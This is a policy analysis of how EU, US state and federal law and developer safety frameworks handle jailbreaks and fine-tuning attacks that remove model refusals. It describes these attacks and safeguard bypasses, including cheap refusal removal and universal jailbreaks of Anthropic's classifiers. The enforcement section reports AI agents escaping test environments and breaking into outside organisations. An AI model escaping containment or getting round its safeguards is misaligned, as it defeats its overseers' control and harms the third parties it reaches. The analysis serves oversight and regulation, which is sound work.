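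Open-source developers also have a fair point about consistency. Under Commitment 6, a company need not protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. NTIA used the same kind of marginal-risk reasoning. Commitment 5 has no such exemption, so a developer could have to justify publishing a model that is weaker than one already available. However, adding the exemption would let the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone else, as the theft exemption already does.

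### Who signed

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories at that point. Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had published many of the most capable open-weight models, so Measure 5.1 did not bind several of the developers for whom it raises the hardest questions. Article 55 still applies to them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the AI Office may well use the code to judge whether they comply.

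### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model or have others do so (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model.

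Article 92 matters most for attack research because it would let the AI Office run jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks itself instead of relying on a company's report. Its capacity to do this is limited, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A recall order also cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

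The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's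 technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

In November the Commission followed up with the two companies, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitoring is relevant to Measure 5.1 because a company that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to show that its safeguards work.

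Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The Commission can reasonably respond that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The code is more explicit about this, since both companies promised in it to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and the chapter's security measures include isolated test environments. But because the code is voluntary, a fine would have to be based on a breach of the Act.

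Both cases concern containment and incident reporting, not an outsider who jailbroke a model or fine-tuned away its refusals, so the Commission could win both without deciding how robust a safeguard must be. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups point to a more basic obstacle, which is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. For Measure 5.1, that would mean officials or independent testers repeating the attacks that a company says its safeguards withstood.

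## Who answers for a fine-tuned model

The EU code binds the company that developed a model, but often someone else fine-tunes away its refusals. Regulators then have to decide which of them is responsible for the altered copy. The European Commission, California and New York have all relied mainly on counts of computing operations to decide this, but removing refusals takes very few operations.

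### The Commission's one-third threshold

The AI Act recognises in a recital that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it does not say when they become its "provider", the party with a developer's duties. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is training that takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

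If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, they instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The new provider's duties depend on the original model. For an ordinary model, the new provider must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of that data. For a model with systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

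The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines and treats modifiers as providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they pass the one-third mark. A company that read only the FAQ would think this mark was the whole test and overlook whether the model's risk has changed.

The April 2025 draft, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), proposed much lower, fixed thresholds of roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations for ordinary models and 3 × 10²⁴ for those with systemic risk. The Commission replaced them with a share of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computing power, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers who used the same data differently depending on the size of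 their model.

The change left a gap for modifiers whose extra training pushes a model's total compute past 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for systemic risk. The draft covered them, but the final section on modifiers does not. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. The total crosses the threshold, but the addition is 22% of the original compute. The company is not a provider under the one-third figure, and the original developer never had to assess systemic risk.

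In the draft, the AI Office also assumed that, at the time, "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk". It offered no evidence, and researchers had by then been publishing fine-tuning attacks for a year and a half. The assumption is defensible only if the original developer has already assessed the model as though it no longer refused harmful requests. The Commission left the assumption out of the final text.

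### Half an hour on one processor

The *Badllama 3* attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 30 minutes on a single processor. The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating the operations in such a run:

*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*

*N* is the number of processors, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the most operations a processor can do per second, and *U* the share of that maximum it achieves. To get a generous estimate, let the processor be the fastest in the Commission's own examples, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and let it run at full capacity throughout:

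1 × 1,800 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 1 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸

Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of training effort gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

The attack therefore took at most about one part in 3.5 million of the original training.

| | Operations | Compared with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals (upper estimate) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
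| Threshold in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10²¹ | about 1,700 times |
| Threshold in the final guidelines | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | about 1.2 million times |
| Original training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 3.5 million times |

At the same speed, the single processor would need about 67 years to reach the final threshold.

Counting tokens gives a similar answer for the study by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. The number of parameters is the same in Meta's training and in the fine-tuning, so the share of computing power equals the share of tokens. Even at 1,000 tokens per example and ten passes through the data, the attack would use a million tokens. Meta used 2 trillion, a third of which is about 667 billion.

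Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore takes on no provider duties under the one-third figure. The Commission could still argue that the removal meets the underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, and cite recital 110's phrase on removing guardrails.

The Commission's own reasoning, however, implies that the original provider is already responsible for assessing the risk from copies whose refusals have been removed. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above it will change the risk. Anyone who publishes weights can foresee that people will fine-tune away the refusals, and companies that signed the code must test for it.

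That division of labour is sensible for a model with systemic risk, such as the largest Llama 3.1, but it fails for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the Commission designates such a model individually, its original provider has no duty to assess systemic risk, and a person who removes its safeguards does not acquire one.

Responsibility is easier to assign when the model is hosted. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. OpenAI kept the weights when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could be responsible for the fine-tuned model. The duty would then fall on the company able to inspect the training data and test the result.

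### What a compute threshold can and cannot sort

The best argument for counting operations is certainty, because a company can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. It cannot know in advance how the run will change the model's behaviour, so a rule based on behaviour might leave it unsure whether it was a provider until the run had finished. In its draft, the AI Office called training compute an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty", and considered benchmarks too immature to use for deciding which models the rules cover.

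A high threshold also protects the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with a provider's obligations. For most models, those obligations concern documentation and copyright. If they applied to a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its records, the hospital would have more paperwork but no duty to check whether the model still refused harmful requests.

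Large training runs deserve special treatment. A company that does further training a third as large as the original run may well give the model abilities that its first developer never tested, and only that company knows what went into the further training.

The amount of training poorly predicts how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples weakened its refusals far more than fine-tuning it on about 50,000 harmless instructions. A training threshold low enough to cover the ten examples would also cover nearly every business that fine-tunes a model, so lowering the threshold cannot solve the problem.

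Training that adds dangerous knowledge can stay under the threshold as well. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to try to restore filtered biological knowledge, which would be 0.015% of the original training for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The Commission also lets developers who train a smaller model on the outputs of a "parent" model, a method known as distillation, leave out the computing power used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of its parent's ability while its own counted computing power stays low.

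A separate duty would work better for safeguards. It could require anyone who commercially releases a modified version of a highly capable model to repeat the developer's refusal tests and publish the results, whatever the size of the training run. That would catch many cases where a modification accidentally weakens the safeguards, at little cost. It would not stop a fraudster who removes a model's safeguards for private use, but neither would provider duties, which apply only to those who put a model on the market.

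### SB 1047 and the derivatives of a covered model

California's legislature took a different approach in SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which it passed in August 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Under the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it.

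Below that threshold, the altered copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer stayed responsible for it. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), derivatives in the July version included copies with less fine-tuning than the threshold and copies with other changes made after training. A copy without refusals would have been a derivative no matter how little its maker spent.

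The California Legislature extended the bill's main prohibition to derivatives. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer's safety protocol also had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of modifying the model after training.

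This made developers responsible for fine-tuning attacks, which they could still prevent by withholding the weights. They would have had to judge an open model largely by what it could do once its refusals were removed, as under the stricter reading of the EU code. However, the Llama models published in 2024 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would have mattered for future releases.

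Lawmakers moved the boundary between the original developer's responsibility and the fine-tuner's several times. An amendment quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a newsletter commentary, ended the original developer's responsibility once someone had fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original computing power. Thezvi wanted "fine-tuning" to cover further training of the kind used to build the model. The definition reported by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee is broad enough to include such training, since it covers any adjustment of a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data.

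The fixed figure of 3 × 10²⁵ operations then replaced the percentage, whereas the Commission later replaced a fixed figure with a fraction. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ is 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's third, but for one trained with 10²⁷ it is only 3%. As models grew, modifiers would have taken over responsibility from the original developer after proportionally smaller changes.

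Lawmakers also dropped a test based on ability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early version of the bill would have covered a model below the 10²⁶ threshold if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one above it. This would have included efficient models that needed less training, but developers could have kept disputing how well a model should be expected to perform.

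A little evidence connects the bill to attack research. One of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was the advocacy arm of an organisation behind the suffix attack paper. The bill's backers therefore included people who knew well how safeguards fail. This does not show that any particular study produced the rule on derivatives, which also follows from ordinary ideas about a manufacturer's responsibility for foreseeable misuse.

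### Whether safety belongs to the model

Opponents of SB 1047 could accept the findings of the fine-tuning studies and still reject the rule on derivatives. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the bill would make developers liable for misuse of their models even though they could not predict every use. On this view, the ease of removing safeguards is a reason not to hold the original developer liable, because no amount of care before release can ensure that the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

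Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the more general argument in March 2024, in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. A persuasive email asking customers to update their payment details is routine if their bank sends it and fraudulent if an impostor does. The text may be identical, so a model cannot reliably refuse only the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters.

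If they are right, a test of refusals cannot certify that a model is safe, and fine-tuning removes one weak defence among several rather than turning a safe model into a dangerous one. Responsibility should then fall mostly on the people who misuse the model and on those who can protect the likely victims.

The argument is strong for fraud, propaganda and other harms done with ordinary text, but weaker for the harms in SB 1047. Whether a workable plan for a biological weapon hurts anyone still depends on the circumstances, but few users have a legitimate need for one, and defences such as vaccines take much longer to build than an email filter. The ability to produce such a plan is also a property of the model that a developer can test before publishing the weights. Safety as a whole may depend on context, but the developer is still responsible for testing what it releases.

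Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The first objection resembles the argument from context. The second fits the evidence that a little specialised training can matter more than a lot of general training. The veto left California with no models covered, even though the second objection was a reason to cover more of them.

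### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law also written by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the threshold for a "frontier model" is 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

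On its own, that definition could cover every fine-tuned copy of a frontier model, because the copy's total computing power includes the original training. But the law limits the term "frontier developer" to those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and spends 30 minutes removing its refusals is therefore not a frontier developer, while a company that fine-tunes its own frontier model still is, because it did all the training.

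SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on derivatives, the part of that bill that dealt most directly with fine-tuning attacks. SB 53 requires the original developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, but does not forbid the developer to release a model that would be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards.

Another California law does apply to people who modify models. According to the official digest of SB 53, reproduced by CalMatters, existing law requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, "or a substantial modification" to one, available to Californians. This duty depends on how much the system changes, so a legislature can regulate people who modify models without measuring computing power. However, the law concerns data disclosure and doesn't require any test of safeguards.

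New York's RAISE Act began with broader coverage. According to a client alert published on JD Supra, a legal news site, the original version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Including distilled models would have covered some that inherit frontier abilities without frontier training, but it would still have missed a fine-tune that removed safeguards for a few dollars.

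In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the cost threshold and the rule on distillation and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The wording quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance industry article, counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That phrase fits a company building on its own earlier model better than an outsider modifying a downloaded one. Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

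### The three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals but mentions no rule for models modified by someone other than the developer.

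Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If evaluators tested only the original version of an open-weight model, they would be approving something that users could change within an hour. Requiring separate approval for every altered copy would mean that thousands of ordinary fine-tuners needed a licence. Evaluators could avoid both problems by fine-tuning the model themselves, as an attacker would, before approving it.

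Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the requirements in the original version, H.R. 9925, varied with the developer's size. Such tiers protect small businesses that adapt models, but company size, like computing power, is a poor indicator of whether a modification has removed a model's safeguards.

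The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The evaluators could run fine-tuning attacks while the developer could still withhold the weights. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Its effect on open-weight models depends on whether "their" models include copies that others have altered. If they do, the draft would revive much of SB 1047's rule on derivatives, along with the objections to it. If they don't, someone harmed by a model stripped of its safeguards would have to find and sue whoever removed them.

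## Developers' own safety frameworks

Laws on modified models mostly apply after a model's release. Developers decide whether to release a model, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a framework that explains how they make that decision. These frameworks can draw on attack findings without citing them, because the companies employ attack researchers and run the same attacks on their own models.

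### What the first versions assumed

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. A model also reached ASL-3 if it could meet either condition after further training costing less than 1% of the original. Anthropic wrote that refusal training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" on that budget, so refusals could not keep a model out of ASL-3.

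Gade and colleagues removed the refusals of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200, well within the budget of 1% of the model's training cost, which was about $5,530 by their figures. Anthropic's sentence has no citation, and their study cannot be its source because the policy came out before all the main fine-tuning studies of 2023. Anthropic must have relied on its own experience or on older work.

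The policy also covered benign fine-tuning, which NIST later left out of its misuse guidance. If Anthropic offered automated fine-tuning, it would filter customers' data and check that the training had not weakened the model's harmlessness. Expert red-teamers had to attack an ASL-3 model through every form of access offered, including fine-tuning and published weights. The model passed only if they could not get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic conceded that passing might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights.

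OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) scored models' risk from low to critical, both before and after mitigations. The company would release only models that scored medium or lower after mitigations. For the pre-mitigation score, it planned to test versions without safeguards that had been fine-tuned for the misuse in question.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) followed in May. It treated theft of model weights as serious partly because a thief could remove the safeguards. For some dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind would set a robustness target and release the model only after showing that its safeguards met it. The framework described the strictest level, at which nobody could access the ability, as an open research problem.

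Meta was the last to publish a framework, in 2025, although the attack findings mattered most to a company that released its model weights openly. Version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic plan. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would "stop development".

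### The versions of late 2026

| Developer | First or early version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expert red team must fail to get catastrophic help, through every form of access | Safeguards at least as robust as its first classifiers, with no guarantee against adaptive attackers |
| OpenAI | No release if the risk after mitigations is above medium | No release of a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
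| Google DeepMind | Robustness target for some abilities | Higher security standard for models with misuse risks |
| Meta | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Apply a table of measures if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |

Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. It separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have a strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but "cannot make guarantees".

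The standard for safeguards has changed with the evidence. In 2023, safeguards had to prevent a red team from getting seriously dangerous help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required them to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. By 2026, they only had to make circumvention difficult to repeat and sustain. The latest wording is the most realistic, since the UK institute had found a jailbreak in every system it tested, but it is the hardest for an outsider to apply. A jailbreak that works for three days before Anthropic blocks it could count as a failure of the safeguards or as proof that the response worked.

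Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as the first ones has a similar weakness. If attackers improve, a classifier that still stops every attack from 2025 will protect the public less than it did then.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the single score after mitigations with separate judgments about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators still test a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they fine-tune the model if OpenAI intends to publish its weights. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI lists red-teaming and jailbreak bounties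 as possible evidence but doesn't specify how many hours of expert attack a safeguard must withstand.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, reports that the update adds security measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The review considers the update an improvement overall, but finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

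The opening of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* no longer includes the words "stop development". The sentence that contained them now commits Meta only to the measures in a table, so readers have to check the table to learn whether Meta would stop. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That may be true of testing, but the framework's main promise on unmitigated risk is weaker.

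These documents barely mention outside attack research. Anthropic's version 3.4 uses RAND's scale of security levels but cites no study of jailbreaks or fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) credits the "broader conversation" about such frameworks. The influence of attack research is easier to see in individual release decisions, where the companies had to say what they had tested.

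### gpt-oss and the attacker's version of a model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before doing so, OpenAI had to assess under its framework whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the High capability level. At that level, the model would have needed safeguards that no open-weight model can keep.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues at OpenAI, describes the test. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it on expert material about creating biological threats and taught it to use a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag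 exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

This test went further than the attacks of 2023 because it taught the model new skills, a risk that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had raised with NTIA. The attacker also had OpenAI's own training software and staff, which few criminals could match.

The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. Its biological ability was at most slightly higher than that of other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High even after this training, and OpenAI released the model.

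The result is strong evidence that removing the refusals would not by itself have created a severe new danger in August 2025. It has several limits, however:

- The team measured answers and practice exercises. Nobody tested whether a novice with the altered model could do the laboratory work.
- "Below High" is OpenAI's own judgment about o3. The comparison is only as good as that judgment, and in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology as a precaution.
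- The team attacked only the larger model and only in two fields.
- Training methods improve, and the weights will still be in circulation when they do.
- OpenAI did not release the altered model or its training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

Comparing the model with other open-weight models raises a problem that NTIA had left unsolved, which is that small increases in risk can add up. OpenAI relied on this comparison less than NTIA did because it had also found that the model was below High in absolute terms.

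Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft to METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, and to Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers commented on the method but did not run the attack themselves, so their review is weaker evidence than an independent test.

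The people involved make the influence of attack research unusually easy to trace. Kang had co-written the study in which fine-tuning removed GPT-4's refusals. Wallace, who led OpenAI's test, had published research in 2019 on short pieces of text that mislead language models whatever the rest of the input, a forerunner of the suffix attack. Attack researchers were designing and reviewing OpenAI's release test, so they did not have to persuade policymakers from outside.

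### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. The threshold here was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

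The main new safeguard was a set of constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages and Claude's answers. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and has a language model generate many examples of each, including disguised requests. The classifiers learn from these examples. The output classifier checks each answer as Claude produces it and can cut it off partway through. This addresses a weakness in refusal training, which Qi, Panda and colleagues had found mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If a jailbreak gets Claude to begin by agreeing, the classifier still checks the rest of the answer.

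Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the company published the results of a public trial soon afterwards.

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private bounty on a prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours, up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test of an improved version | 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
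| Public trial, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

Quoting only the top row gives a false impression. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for ordinary use. The improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic than an unguarded model and needed about 24% more computing power. However, attackers beat a classifier of this kind within a week, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The paper's subtitle, which describes defending against universal jailbreaks "across thousands of hours", is true of the prototype.

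In these tests, a universal jailbreak was a single method that got detailed answers to all or nearly all of a list of forbidden questions. Anthropic worries about these more than about single failures because a weapon takes many steps. Suppose a would-be attacker needs answers to 50 questions, has to find a new trick for each, and runs a 2% risk of being caught each time. If the risks are independent, the chance of being caught at least once is

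1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If a harmful task requires answers to 50 questions, a universal jailbreak lets an attacker use the same trick for all of them. Stopping universal jailbreaks is therefore a sensible goal even for a company that cannot stop every harmful answer. It would be a poor goal for preventing harms that require only a single answer, such as a convincing scam email.

In May 2025 Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, and promised to monitor use, track the trading of jailbreaks and train new classifiers on the attacks it found. Days after Claude Opus 4 launched, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI reported that a colleague had taken about six hours to get more than 15 pages of instructions for a chemical weapon from the model. Nobody tested the instructions, and Anthropic had focused its classifiers on biological threats. Gleave's report still shows that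 it is dangerous to describe ASL-3 as protection against all the weapons its threshold covers.

### An attack finding used to relax a security rule

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. They had previously excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states. Version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders in general and any insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

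In the change log it still publishes, Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to the threat of jailbreaks. The weapons threshold is based on a scenario in which large numbers of people use a model without safeguards, which Anthropic considers "more likely to occur through a universal jailbreak than via model theft". The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk.

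Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objected that a company should not lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. The timing does look bad. Anthropic's reasoning is also incomplete, because the company can block a jailbreak once it learns of it but cannot recall stolen weights. Theft could therefore account for much of the expected harm, even if it is much less likely than a jailbreak.

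The argument would be stronger as a reason to spend more on addressing jailbreaks first. Google DeepMind's latest framework takes the opposite approach, adding protection against insiders to the security standard for misuse risks.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's first policy had already allowed for giving vetted users abilities withheld from the public, for example for cancer research. In 2026 the company built two products on this idea. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which permits work that Fable's safeguards would block.

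Checking who is asking is a better compromise than giving everyone the same refusals. A hospital's security team, for example, may need a working exploit to test its own network. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the text of a request lacks this kind of context, which the check supplies.

But the arrangement makes the public product depend heavily on the robustness of its safeguards. Because Fable is not a weaker model, a universal jailbreak would give an anonymous user much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, although some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse. A stolen password for a Mythos account would give the same access without a jailbreak. Someone who stole the weights would have both products, because the classifiers are not part of the weights.

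A pair of products also requires two kinds of evidence. Tests of Mythos can show how dangerous the underlying model is, but only attacks on Fable can show how well the public version is guarded. A regulator would be wrong to treat a low rate of harmful answers from Fable as evidence about the underlying model, because the safeguards may be what keeps that rate low.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared its findings with those from bounties run on the biological classifiers from April to September.

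If the result holds up, Anthropic can repeat a large red-team exercise whenever it changes a classifier. However, the company designed the attacker, chose the comparison and judged the outcome. An attacker trained on known methods may also miss the same weaknesses that the defence misses, so Anthropic still needs the bounties as a check.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI now separates access in a similar way. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

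For other users, the company relied on layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, used classifiers that monitored the model's internal activity as well as its output, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a substantial improvement, but 8.5% would be far too high if refusals were the only safeguard, since an attacker can try again. The figure covers only the model layer, and OpenAI gives no success rate for attacks on all the layers together. A fixed set of tests also does not show how well Astra would resist attackers who adapt to it, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defences.

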